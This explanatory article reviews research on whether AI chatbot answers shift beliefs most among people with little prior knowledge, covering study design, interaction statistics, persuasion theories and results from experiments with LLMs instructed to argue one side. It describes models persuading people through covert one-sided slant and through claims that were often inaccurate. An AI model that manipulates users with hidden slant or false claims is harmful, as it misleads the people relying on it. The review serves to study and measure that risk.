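# Do AI answers shift beliefs most among people with the least prior knowledge?

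## What does the question mean, and how would a study answer it?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In controlled experiments, a few minutes of conversation with an LLM has changed people's opinions on public policy, their belief in conspiracy theories and their answers to factual questions. Whether the people who know least about a subject change their minds most is a separate question, and harder to settle.

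Suppose a transport planner and her neighbour both ask the same chatbot whether their city should charge drivers for entering the centre. She has read evaluations of such charges for years, and he has never thought about them. Before asking, each rates the idea from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The planner marks 80 and the neighbour 50. Both get a fluent answer with nine factual claims, seven of which favour the charge. Afterwards the planner marks 84 and the neighbour 62. He moved three times as far as she did. The obvious explanation, that he had less knowledge to weigh against what he read, may be right, but these four numbers fit several other explanations equally well.

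A persuasion effect is the average difference in belief between people who received an AI message and comparable people who did not, usually measured in points on a scale like this one. A moderator is a characteristic of the person or subject that the size of the effect varies with. If uninformed people are easier to persuade, then one moderator is prior knowledge, meaning what a person knew about the subject before the AI answered. This matters most when the chatbot has a covert slant, a one-sided tendency that users aren't told about, whether it comes from instructions or from training. The planner might notice if the seven-to-two balance of claims misrepresents the evidence on road charges, but the neighbour has no obvious way to.

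### Five ways of knowing less

"Knows less" could mean five things about the neighbour. He may have little prior knowledge of road charging and would fail a quiz on it. Topic familiarity may be low, either for him or for the public at large, as it would be if no city in his country had tried such a charge. His initial confidence may be low, meaning that he is unsure of his own answer before he sees the AI's. He may have high trust in AI and expect chatbots to give reliable information. Or he may have low AI literacy, meaning that he knows little about how AI systems work and fail, even if he knows a lot about traffic.

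Knowledge and confidence go together often enough that researchers sometimes use one as a stand-in for the other, but they can differ. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tried out 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts with 90 undergraduates. The students chose the right answer 47 percent of the time, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing, yet their confidence averaged 64 percent. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so the figures do not measure how overconfident people are in general, but they do show that a confidence rating can be a poor substitute for a test.

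Expertise is also distinct from distrust of AI. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on decisions made with AI help, participants who rated their own expertise higher moved less, yet reported more moral trust in the AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that LLMs can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut political opinion change by 48 percent, but trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, a drop that chance could easily explain.

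### How far people move on average

Any difference between people has to be compared with the average effect. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in three experiments with British adults. The experiments included 42,357 different people; the reported total of 76,977 counts people again if they returned for another experiment. Participants rated their agreement with a position, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points on the 100-point scale.

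Talking with a model shifted opinion more than reading a message it had written. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted opinion by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation by 3.6 points more. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained.

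Of the eight strategies that the researchers wrote into the models' instructions, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points, but 30 percent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive configurations, compared with 16 percent on average. This dependence on information is one reason to expect prior knowledge to matter, because people learn nothing new from facts they already know.

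*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI models with several classes of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI shifted political attitudes 8.2 points more than randomly recruited laypeople did, 5.6 more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it no longer out-persuaded debaters who had trained against it. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

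Older results varied a good deal. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants, all of which compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference was nearly zero, at 0.02 of a standard deviation, but about 76 percent of the variation among the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Neither the model, the format of the exchange nor the subject area accounted for these differences alone. Together they explained 82 percent, but a formula with six coefficients fitted to twelve data points will often fit that well, and the researchers warn of overfitting. Their literature search ended in May 2025, before the contests with debaters. They also did not compare informed with uninformed participants, so the variation they found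 is not evidence for or against an effect of knowledge.

Nearly all these figures come from studies in which researchers told models to persuade paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey.

### Finding out who moved most

The planner's 4 points and the neighbour's 12 are before-and-after changes, and people change their answers for reasons unrelated to what an AI told them. Some people think more about a question after answering it once, some place a slider carelessly, and some read the wording differently the second time. A control group answers the same questions both times without seeing the AI's message. Subtracting the control group's change from the change among people who saw the message removes these influences.

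Subtracting the control group's change can alter a conclusion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with a chatbot that was not instructed to persuade, while a control group chatted with one about travel. Opinions were more spread out after the policy conversations than before, and the increase was statistically significant, but it was no longer significant when compared with the travel group.

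Regression to the mean is a subtler problem. Someone who marks 80 on a scale has probably marked a little above their settled view, because extreme answers are partly due to chance. If asked again, they tend to answer closer to the middle. Orchinik and Rand had the AI argue for a higher answer with people who began below 40 and a lower answer with people who began above 60, so this drift looks exactly like persuasion. They acknowledge that their before-and-after changes are not clean causal estimates. Their comparison between people with and without the warning is clean, because both groups drift alike.

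For knowledge the drift is a serious nuisance, because uninformed people may well give less steady answers. Some invented numbers show how serious. Let settled opinions average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and let every answer include some random wobble. If the wobble has a standard deviation of 5 points among the informed, those who first answer 80 will average about 78 the second time, with no AI involved. If it is 15 points among the uninformed, those who first answer 80 will average about 69. An AI that argued downwards would seem to have moved the uninformed by 11 points and the informed by 2 when it had moved nobody. The protection is a control group at each level of knowledge:

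gap = (AI group − control group, among the less informed) − (AI group − control group, among the better informed)

Even if a study finds a clear difference in belief change between people who know more and people who know less, knowledge may not be the cause. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to the AI, but not to become transport planners. Planners differ from their neighbours in education, interest and initial confidence, and perhaps also in need for cognition, the disposition to enjoy effortful thinking. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting an AI adviser. If such people also tend to know more, researchers who measure only knowledge will wrongly conclude that it explains the resistance.

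Researchers can assign some moderators at random, such as the warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) randomized which participants were led to see the chatbot as politically biased. It reports that people given the stronger version of this treatment found the model less persuasive, by 0.31 of a standard deviation, and trusted AI chatbots somewhat less in general. A study could assign knowledge the same way, by briefing a random half of the participants before the conversation. But a briefing also raises confidence and can shift the opinion itself, so it would not isolate the effect of knowledge perfectly either.

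A study also has to choose how to measure prior knowledge. Asking people how much they know is quick, but their answers mix knowledge with self-confidence. A quiz avoids that problem but covers only what its author thought to ask, and a general political quiz may be a poor measure of what people know about road charging. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded political knowledge, trust in AI and people's confidence in their attitudes separately, so an analyst can at least tell them apart.

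Headroom may be the most common source of confusion. It is how far a belief can still move in the direction of the message before it reaches the end of the scale. The planner started at 80 and had 20 points left, while the neighbour had 50. She covered 20 percent of her remaining distance and he covered 24 percent, so by that measure they moved almost equally. In the *Science* experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed, even though the researchers had chosen the issues for the first experiment partly to keep opinions away from the ends of the scale. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the starting position mattered more than anything the experimenters varied. If informed people already lean toward the position the AI defends, they will move less for that reason alone. If the AI always argues against the starting view, people with the most extreme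 opinions have the most room to move, and they may be the informed ones.

Whether the message is true also matters. An informed person often already believes a true claim and has grounds to reject a false one. Researchers therefore look for a truth advantage, which is how much more persuasive an adviser is when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. A study that uses only true or only false messages cannot detect it.

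### The arithmetic of weak tests

Suppose a team avoids all these problems. It recruits 2,000 people, half of whom talk to the AI, and opinions afterwards have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average effect, which is the typical amount by which chance in sampling throws the estimate off, is 2 × 25 / √2000, or about 1.1 points. A true effect of 10 points is about nine times that, so the team would almost certainly detect it.

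Now the team splits the sample at the middle score of a knowledge quiz. The gap between the effects in the two halves depends on four averages of 500 people each, while the main effect depended on two averages of 1,000. Each of the four has a variance of 25² / 500 = 1.25, and together they add up to 5. The standard error is the square root of 5, about 2.2, which is double that of the main effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman derives the same doubling in general form in his post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The standard error is 4σ/√N for the gap and 2σ/√N for the main effect, where σ is the standard deviation and N is the number of participants.

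A gap is conventionally called significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 4.4 points here. Suppose the AI truly moves the less informed half by 12 points and the better informed half by 8. That 4-point gap is large by the standards of this field, since one group moves 50 percent more than the other. But the estimates will scatter around 4, below the threshold, so the team will miss the gap 57 percent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, keeping the average effect at 10 points.

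| True effect, less informed / better informed | Gap | Chance that 2,000 people reveal it | People needed for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 / 9 | 2 points | 15% | 19,600 |
| 12 / 8 | 4 points | 43% | 4,900 |
| 13 / 7 | 6 points | 77% | 2,200 |
| 14 / 6 | 8 points | 95% | 1,200 |

Finding the average effect with the same reliability would take about 200 people. Gelman's factor of 16 applies when the gap is half the size of the main effect. The gap is then half as large and its estimate is twice as noisy, so the test is four times weaker. Making up for that takes 16 times as many people, because precision grows only with the square root of the sample. The factor depends on the shape of the difference, and *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts these shapes into 12 types. A modest study would detect the difference if the AI moved uninformed people by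 20 points and informed people not at all. That pattern is unlikely given the average effects, since informed people probably move too, but less.

Weak tests also exaggerate the gaps they do detect. If the true gap is 2 points, any estimate that passes the 4.4-point threshold is more than double the truth. In Gelman's example, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting its main effect and a 10 percent chance of detecting an interaction half that size. The interactions that do reach significance are estimated, on average, at more than three times their true value. This exaggeration is reason enough to be suspicious of a large gap found in a small study.

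The number of participants is only a rough guide to a study's chance of detecting the gap, because that chance also depends on the quiz and the analysis. If a poor quiz puts one person in five into the wrong half, the 12 and the 8 become 11.2 and 8.8, the apparent gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, and the chance of detecting it drops from 43 to about 19 percent. Much of the 25-point spread exists before anyone talks to the AI, and an analyst can remove it by adjusting for people's first ratings. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, this adjustment reduces the effective standard deviation to 15 and raises the chance of detecting the 4-point gap from 43 to about 85 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues adjust in this way in the *Science* experiments, as does *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared four chatbots with a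 placebo video.

The research-methods blog Data Colada describes the common mistake of concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. In the imaginary study, each half has its own standard error of 1.6 points. An effect of 3.5 points among the less informed would be significant and one of 2.5 points among the better informed would not, but the gap between them is only 1 point, with a standard error of 2.2. Showing that the groups differ requires testing that gap directly. Data Colada also describes researchers who get a disappointing result, split the sample by something like the father's age, and report a split that gives a significant result.

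Testing many moderators can also produce false alarms, even when everyone is honest. Fourteen independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 51 percent chance of producing at least one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of their participants and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows, to limit the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Starting attitude and knowledge of the issue remained significant after the correction, though the researchers suspect that the attitude result is partly headroom. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with less knowledge and 5.4 among people with more. This is good evidence that the AI's margin over humans varies with knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the AI's persuasion effect against a control group does. The margin could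 be smaller among informed people because they resist the AI, or because human persuaders do better with them.

### What a null result can show

Many studies report that knowledge, or something close to it, did not moderate the effect. How informative that finding is depends on the confidence interval, the range of true values that the data leave plausible. If the team with 2,000 participants and no adjustment observes a gap of 1 point, the interval runs from −3.4 to 5.4. That range extends from the informed moving about 40 percent further than the uninformed to the uninformed moving about 70 percent further than the informed, so the result doesn't establish which group moves more, or whether they differ at all. With 50,000 participants, the interval would extend less than a point on either side of the estimate, and a gap near zero would rule out any difference of practical importance.

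Even a narrow interval applies only to the people in the sample and what the researchers measured. The *Science* experiments admitted only fluent English speakers who had passed a short writing test, which may have excluded some of the least informed people. Education, news reading and interest in politics are related to knowledge of road charging but are not the same as it, so a null result for any of them does not test whether knowledge matters.

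Knowledge may still matter even if a study finds no difference between the less informed and better informed halves of its sample. It may protect people in one way and expose them in another, and the two effects may cancel out. The relation may also change direction as knowledge increases. Suppose an AI moves the least informed third of people by 6 points because they barely follow the argument, the middle third by 12, and the best informed third by 6 because they can answer it. If the study splits these people at the median, each half moves by 8 points on average.

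## Why might people who know less be easier to move, and why might they not?

Psychologists and political scientists were debating this long before chatbots existed. Their theories differ on who moves most because they attribute different effects to knowledge. Knowledge could make a belief firmer, lead a person to notice more messages, help them judge an argument, or make little difference.

### Belief as a weighted average

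The simplest reason to expect uninformed people to move further comes from Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The political scientist Alexander Coppock (2019) describes a common version, the "normal-normal" model, in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*. A person has a best guess, the evidence provides an estimate, and both are uncertain. The new belief is an average of the two, weighted by precision, which is one divided by the squared uncertainty.

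Let m be the person's belief before the AI answers and s₀ their uncertainty about it. Let x be the position that the answer implies and sₓ the error that the person ascribes to the source. Then:

new belief = (m/s₀² + x/sₓ²) / (1/s₀² + 1/sₓ²)

Subtracting m and simplifying gives the size of the change:

shift = s₀² / (s₀² + sₓ²) × (x − m)

The fraction is the share of the gap that the person closes. Suppose two residents, Omar and Lena, both rate the road charge at 30, and a chatbot's answer implies 70. Both assume the chatbot has an error of 20 points. Omar has hardly thought about road charges, so his s₀ is 20. His fraction is 400/800, so he moves 20 of the 40 points. Lena has studied them, and her s₀ is 5. Her fraction is 25/425, or about 6 percent, so she moves 2.4 points. But if Omar distrusts chatbots and assumes an error of 60 points, his fraction falls to 400/4,000 and he moves only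 4 points, not much more than Lena's 2.4.

Readers give a covert slant the same weight as the rest of the answer. Suppose a balanced answer would have implied 60, and the slant adds 10 points that nobody notices. When Omar trusts the chatbot, the slant moves his opinion by 5 points. When he distrusts it, the slant moves him by 1 point, and for Lena the figure is 0.6. Distrust weakens the slant's effect on Omar, but it also cuts what he learns from the balanced part of the answer from 15 points to 3.

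Lena's protection weakens as she asks more times. If she and Omar each ask nine times and treat every answer as independent evidence, Omar absorbs 9 points of the slant and Lena 3.6. That is two and a half times as much as Lena, down from over eight times as much after one answer. Nine answers from one AI model share the same slant, so neither should treat them as independent, but people may do so anyway. Coppock mentions a model by Bohren (2016) in which people who make this mistake can fail to converge on the truth.

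The formula has no term for knowledge, only s₀, the uncertainty a person feels. If Omar were wrongly sure of himself, with an s₀ of 5, he would move just as little as Lena. Knowledge may also change sₓ. A planner who recognises the evaluations a chatbot cites may trust the answer more than her neighbour does. To move 20 points, Lena would have to assume that the chatbot's error is only 5 points, a quarter of what Omar assumes.

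Some evidence fits the weighted average. In *When and why are campaigns' persuasive effects small*, messages about Joe Biden had larger effects than messages about Donald Trump, whom voters had firmer beliefs about. However, this compares two candidates, not people who know more with people who know less. In laboratory studies from the 1960s, participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns, one mostly blue and the other mostly red, and judged which urn the balls came from. They consistently revised their estimates by less than Bayes' rule required.

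Coppock's main objection is that Bayesian updating on its own is compatible with almost any pattern of belief change, because people can have any prior belief and any view of the source. He imagines climate sceptics who put the probability of climate change at 1 percent and think that scientists would report warming with probability 0.99 if it were real and 0.98 if it were not. Reading such a report should raise their belief only to 1.01 percent. If they had instead put those two probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, the same rule would have taken them to about 8 percent. The prediction that uninformed people move further therefore also depends on assuming that they feel less certain, trust the source about as much as informed people do, and start about as far from its answer.

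### Receiving a message and accepting it

The formula holds only if Omar reads and understands the answer, but much political information never reaches the people who know least. In 1962 the political scientist Philip Converse described a paradox in election surveys. Voters who switched sides between elections often knew less than those who stayed put, even though people commonly assume that voters switch in response to information. His explanation, as John Zaller summarised it in *Bringing Converse Back In* (1990), implied that moderately sophisticated voters are sometimes the easiest to persuade, because they follow campaigns closely enough to hear the messages but lack the sophistication to resist them.

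Zaller developed this into the Receive-Accept-Sample model in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) credits the model's main ideas, including a two-step view of attitude change, to earlier work by Converse, the psychologist William McGuire and others. To change their mind, a person must first receive a message, meaning encounter and understand it, and then accept it. Political awareness makes people more likely to receive messages but less likely to accept those that conflict with their political leanings. According to the axioms in *Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist such messages only if they know enough to see the conflict.

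Multiplying the two probabilities shows why the middle can move most. Suppose a campaign message reaches 20 percent of the least informed people, 60 percent of the moderately informed and 90 percent of the best informed, and that 80, 50 and 10 percent of those it reaches accept it. Then the shares who change their minds are:

- least informed: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- moderately informed: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
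- best informed: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

A chatbot user has asked the question and has the answer on the screen. If that makes reception 1 for everybody, the shares become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, with the least informed highest. The same can happen in presidential campaigns, where, according to notes on Zaller's book *The nature and origins of mass opinion*, so much information circulates that the least aware are the most susceptible.

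But setting reception to 1 assumes that everyone who sees an answer understands it, and some users may not. If only half of the least informed users understand the answer, along with 80 percent of the middle group and all of the best informed, the shares are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10. If fewer than half of the least informed understand it, the middle group leads again. A chatbot can explain itself in simpler words, which should help, but only if the user realises that they have misunderstood.

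People also have to ask an AI before its answer can change their minds. Experimenters remove this step by assigning people to a conversation, but outside a study, those who know least about road charges may never think to ask about them. If 10, 30 and 60 percent of the three groups ask, then 4, 12 and 6 percent of them change their minds. The least informed could therefore be the easiest to persuade in a conversation and still account for little of the opinion change in the population.

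Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, came close to testing what happens when everyone has received the message. They used a survey of 3,609 Canadian voters, with about 80 interviews on each of the 47 days of the 1988 election campaign. A proposed free trade agreement with the United States dominated the campaign. Awareness clearly predicted reception, with 65 percent of the most aware third knowing where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. The researchers then looked only at people who knew this. Among those predisposed to oppose the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 0.66 at the bottom of the awareness scale and by 0.55 at the top.

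The least aware moved further, as the model implies when everyone has received the message, but only by a fifth, compared with the eightfold difference in the invented numbers. The survey is an imperfect test of how a chatbot would affect beliefs, because voters heard both sides and different people were interviewed on different days. Dobrzynska and Blais also object that Zaller's predictions depend on how intense and familiar a message is. Since nobody has defined either precisely, a defender of the model can explain away almost any result afterwards.

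If informed people resist by recognising which side a message comes from, they lose that defence when an answer hides its slant. Their acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.1 should then rise toward the 0.8 of the least informed. The same notes on Zaller's book suggest that the most aware can even be the most open to influence, as in the early stages of the Vietnam War, when people had little access to opposing information.

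In Zaller's account, stored knowledge can also limit attitude change in people who don't resist new claims. *Basic Processes of "Attitude Change"* (Zaller, 1992) describes a change of attitude as a change in the balance of considerations, the reasons for and against that a person has in mind. Suppose one person has one reason on each side and another has twenty, and both accept all nine claims in the chatbot's answer, seven for the charge and two against. The share of favourable reasons rises from 50 to 73 percent for the first person, but only to 55 percent for the second. However, recent considerations come to mind most easily, so right after the conversation both may answer mainly from the nine new claims. In a survey taken then, informed and uninformed people could look more alike than they would a month later.

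### Judging the argument

In Zaller's model, people mostly take cues from political leaders they trust. Zaller accepts that engaged citizens can think up counterarguments but doubts that they do so often enough in politics to matter. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, makes this kind of thinking central. Elaboration means thinking through the arguments in a message. People's need for cognition affects their willingness to do this, and their knowledge affects their ability. Those who are both willing and able follow what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and whether they change their minds depends on the quality of the arguments. Others take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the source's apparent expertise.

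Knowledge helps people argue against a bad case, but it also helps them see when a case is good. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested this with 120 psychology students. To measure working knowledge, or what a person can recall about a subject, they gave the students two minutes to list their beliefs about environmental preservation and two more to list relevant things they had done. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview in which a biology student argued against preservation.

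The researchers randomly varied the arguments. Strong ones cited credible sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while weak ones relied on sources such as a friend's father who was on the board of a car company. Each argument came in a short version and one about twice as long that added almost no information. The table shows averages of the published group means, which the researchers adjusted for the students' initial opinions. On this 15-point scale, higher numbers mean less support for preservation, and the average before reading was 2.2.

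| Working knowledge | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Medium | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| High | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Overall, students with more working knowledge changed their opinions less. But almost all of that difference came from the weak arguments, where the low-knowledge group ended 2.2 points further toward the message than the high-knowledge group. With strong arguments, the difference was only 0.3 points. Length made a clear difference only to the low-knowledge group. These students rated the strong arguments as more valid than the weak ones but were no more likely to be persuaded by them.

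Each combination of knowledge, argument strength and length had only 8 to 14 students, so the exact numbers are shaky. The effect of argument strength changed steadily with knowledge, and that trend was statistically significant, but the trend for length was not. The measure of knowledge also mixed knowledge with commitment. The number of things students had done for the environment predicted resistance better than the number of beliefs they listed, so some of the resistance may have come from being an environmentalist rather than from being informed.

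The low-knowledge students recalled an average of 2.49 of the three arguments, and the high-knowledge students 2.73. It therefore seems reasonable for studies of AI to assume that people with little knowledge take in nearly as much as people with more from a short, plain text they have agreed to read. How much students could list about psychological research did not predict how far they moved on preservation, which supports measuring knowledge with a quiz on the subject itself.

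Chatbot answers are often long and full of specifics, and people who can't assess those specifics could treat the length and detail as a reason to agree. Petty and Cacioppo found in 1984 that people who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. The link between the number of checkable claims and persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could partly reflect such a rule, but it could equally reflect people learning from the claims. A study would have to vary the number and quality of claims independently, and measure what participants knew beforehand, to separate these explanations.

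This theory also implies that knowledge protects readers from some kinds of slanted answers better than others. An informed reader has a chance of catching false claims. But if every claim is true and the answer misleads by leaving things out, each argument may survive scrutiny, and only a reader who knows what is missing will object. Going by the strong-argument column, informed people could then move almost as far as everyone else.

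People also don't always use their knowledge impartially. *Working Knowledge, Cognitive Processing, and Attitudes* (Biek, Wood and Chaiken, 1996) examined what makes people process arguments in a biased way. A doctoral dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, proposed that a personal stake in an issue leads people to weigh arguments even-handedly only if they know very little about it, and its two experiments gave this some support. People who know a lot and have something at stake may resist a sound answer as effectively as a slanted one, so a small shift doesn't prove good judgement.

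### Moving in parallel

Coppock claims in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people with very different starting opinions respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. He reports that this holds for old and young people, Republicans and Democrats, and the better and less well educated. The typical effect of an opinion article or a video advertisement is about 5 percentage points. Coppock (2016) found the same general pattern in 20 experiments, and in none of them did a group defined by demographics or prior attitudes move away from the message.

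One of his examples involves people who probably know a lot about policy. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby randomly assigned participants to read or not read a 1,000-word newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. They ran the experiment with about 1,000 people recruited online and again with policy professionals, including Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. In both samples, Democrats and Republicans who read the article favoured a flat tax more than those who did not, by half a point to one point on a 7-point scale. Working in policy evidently didn't prevent people from being persuaded by an opinion article, though a journalist or lawyer may not know much about tax.

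This is weaker evidence about knowledge than it may seem. Education and profession are only proxies for knowledge, and the summary of *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) emphasises partisans on either side rather than informed and uninformed people. "About the same amount" is also imprecise. Coppock gives 3 and 5 percentage points as an example of a difference that a large experiment could detect but that would rarely matter politically, yet 5 points is two-thirds more than 3. If the same ratio held for an AI conversation with an average effect of 10 points, the two groups would move 7.5 and 12.5 points.

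Parallel movement is compatible with the other theories under some conditions. Informed people might feel more certain but also trust a well-sourced answer more. Knowledge might help people follow an argument about as much as it helps them resist it. An answer might also contain facts that are new to almost everyone, including specialists. Coppock says his experiments show whether information changes attitudes but not why, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

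### What each account predicts

The predictions below assume that people have similar starting opinions and equal room to move.

| Account | Who moves most after an AI answer | Effect of a covert slant | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian weighted average | People who feel least certain, if they trust the source | Enters beliefs in proportion to the weight that people give the answer | Certain and uncertain people with equal trust move equally |
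| Receiving and accepting | The least informed if everyone understands the answer; the moderately informed if many do not | Informed people lose protection if they can't tell which side the answer favours | Among people who understood an openly one-sided answer, the informed resist no more than others |
| Elaboration and working knowledge | The least informed if the arguments are weak; little difference if they are strong | Informed people catch false claims more easily than omissions | Argument quality matters equally at every level of knowledge |
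| Parallel persuasion | No group by a wide margin | Moves most people by similar amounts | Large experiments repeatedly find wide gaps between knowledge groups |

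## In political and conspiracy experiments, do less informed people change their minds more?

An ideal test would quiz people on a subject, have a random half of them discuss it with an AI, and compare how much the discussion changed the views of high and low scorers. Several large experiments have come close to this, but most measured something easier than knowledge, such as interest in politics, news reading, education, or whether people had heard the opposing arguments before. Most of the resulting estimates suggest that less informed people change their minds more, but the estimates are imprecise, and it is doubtful how well any of these traits reflects knowledge.

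### Interest in politics and news reading

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed a proposal on each of four subjects: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before most of these answers, participants chatted about the proposal with an AI model for three minutes. The researchers instructed some models to argue the conservative or the liberal side. They told others only to stay on topic and behave naturally, and picked these because earlier tests had placed them toward the right or left on that subject. Participants were randomly assigned to a kind of model, and the chat window looked the same for everyone.

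The researchers measured persuasion with an odds ratio. If people split evenly between the conservative and liberal positions after talking to a model on the liberal side, an odds ratio of 3 means they would split three to one in favor of the conservative position after talking to a model on the conservative side. The ratio was about 3.3 for models instructed to argue a side. For models without such instructions, it was 0.98 (95 percent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17), so they had no detectable effect.

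Aldahoul and colleagues preregistered six moderators, five of which describe how receptive or resistant a person might be. The table shows the factor by which the odds ratio changed with each standard deviation increase in the trait, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A figure below 1 means people with more of the trait changed their minds less.

| Trait | Models without instructions to argue | Models with instructions to argue |
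|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 1.23 (1.01 to 1.49) | 0.76 (0.58 to 1.00) |
| Breadth of news use | 1.08 (0.90 to 1.29) | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.15) |
| Familiarity with LLMs | 0.99 (0.79 to 1.24) | 0.94 (0.69 to 1.27) |
| Trust in LLMs | 0.97 (0.81 to 1.17) | 1.20 (0.93 to 1.55) |
| Belief that LLMs are neutral | 0.83 (0.69 to 0.99) | 1.26 (0.98 to 1.63) |

None of these estimates was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, though those for interest in politics and belief in neutrality came closest to significance. The researchers conclude that the persuasion was not confined to the least informed.

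Only the right-hand column bears on whether knowledge protects people, because the models without instructions had no average effect for knowledge to reduce. When the researchers pooled all the conversations, the figure for political interest was 1.04, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.21. This is weaker evidence of no difference than it looks, because it combines estimates on opposite sides of 1.

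Among people who talked to a model instructed to argue, 0.76 is a sizeable difference. It implies an odds ratio of about 4.3 for someone one standard deviation below the average in political interest, and 2.5 for someone one standard deviation above it. At one end of the interval the two ratios would be 5.7 and 1.9, and at the other end they would be the same. For news use, the ratios would be 4.8 for narrow users and 2.3 for broad users at one end of the interval, and 2.9 and 3.8 at the other, which reverses the order. These results are compatible with either a large advantage for the informed or none.

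Aldahoul and colleagues regard the estimates for interest and neutrality as noise because they change direction between the columns. They may be right, but the two estimates for political interest are nearly three standard errors apart if treated as independent, a gap that chance alone seldom produces. People interested in politics might be swayed by a slight political slant in an ordinary answer but recognise and discount open advocacy. Nobody predicted this pattern, so it should be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

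Two features of the study could have hidden a real difference. The researchers planned for up to 2,000 participants but stopped at about 1,500 because the models without instructions clearly weren't going to show an effect. The stopping rule wasn't based on the moderator tests, which needed the larger sample more. Participants also typed nothing in 391 of the chats, and the main analysis includes those chats. If people with little interest in politics did this more often, they would seem harder to persuade than they are.

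The sixth moderator was whether the model argued against the participant's own party. People moved less when it did, by a factor of 0.51 (0.31 to 0.83), and this was the only result that remained significant after correction. It fits Zaller's idea that people resist a message once they recognise it as coming from the other side. However, the researchers had predicted no difference, and their pilot study had suggested the opposite effect.

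### Having heard the counterarguments before

In experiments on conspiracy theories, the AI usually tries to talk people out of a false belief, so their experience with the case against it is a more specific measure of prior knowledge than their interest in politics. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this measure in an experiment with 903 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-5.2 discussed the evidence against the theory with 336 participants and wrote a single tailored message for another 364. A control group of 203 chatted with it about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after the full conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. After adjustment for initial belief, the difference was 13.2 points, with an interval from 10.4 to 16.0.

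Before the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed that they had heard many arguments against the belief and that they had discussed it with people who disagreed. Prior exposure is the average of these two ratings. The next table gives the estimated effect of the full conversation, compared with the control group, for people one standard deviation below and above the average on prior exposure and other traits. The education figures are calculated from the published regression.

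| Trait | Fall in belief, low on the trait | Fall in belief, high on the trait | Change per standard deviation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior exposure to counterarguments | 13.8 | 12.4 | −0.7 (−3.5 to 2.1) |
| Found those arguments weak | 16.4 | 9.4 | −3.5 (−6.4 to −0.6) |
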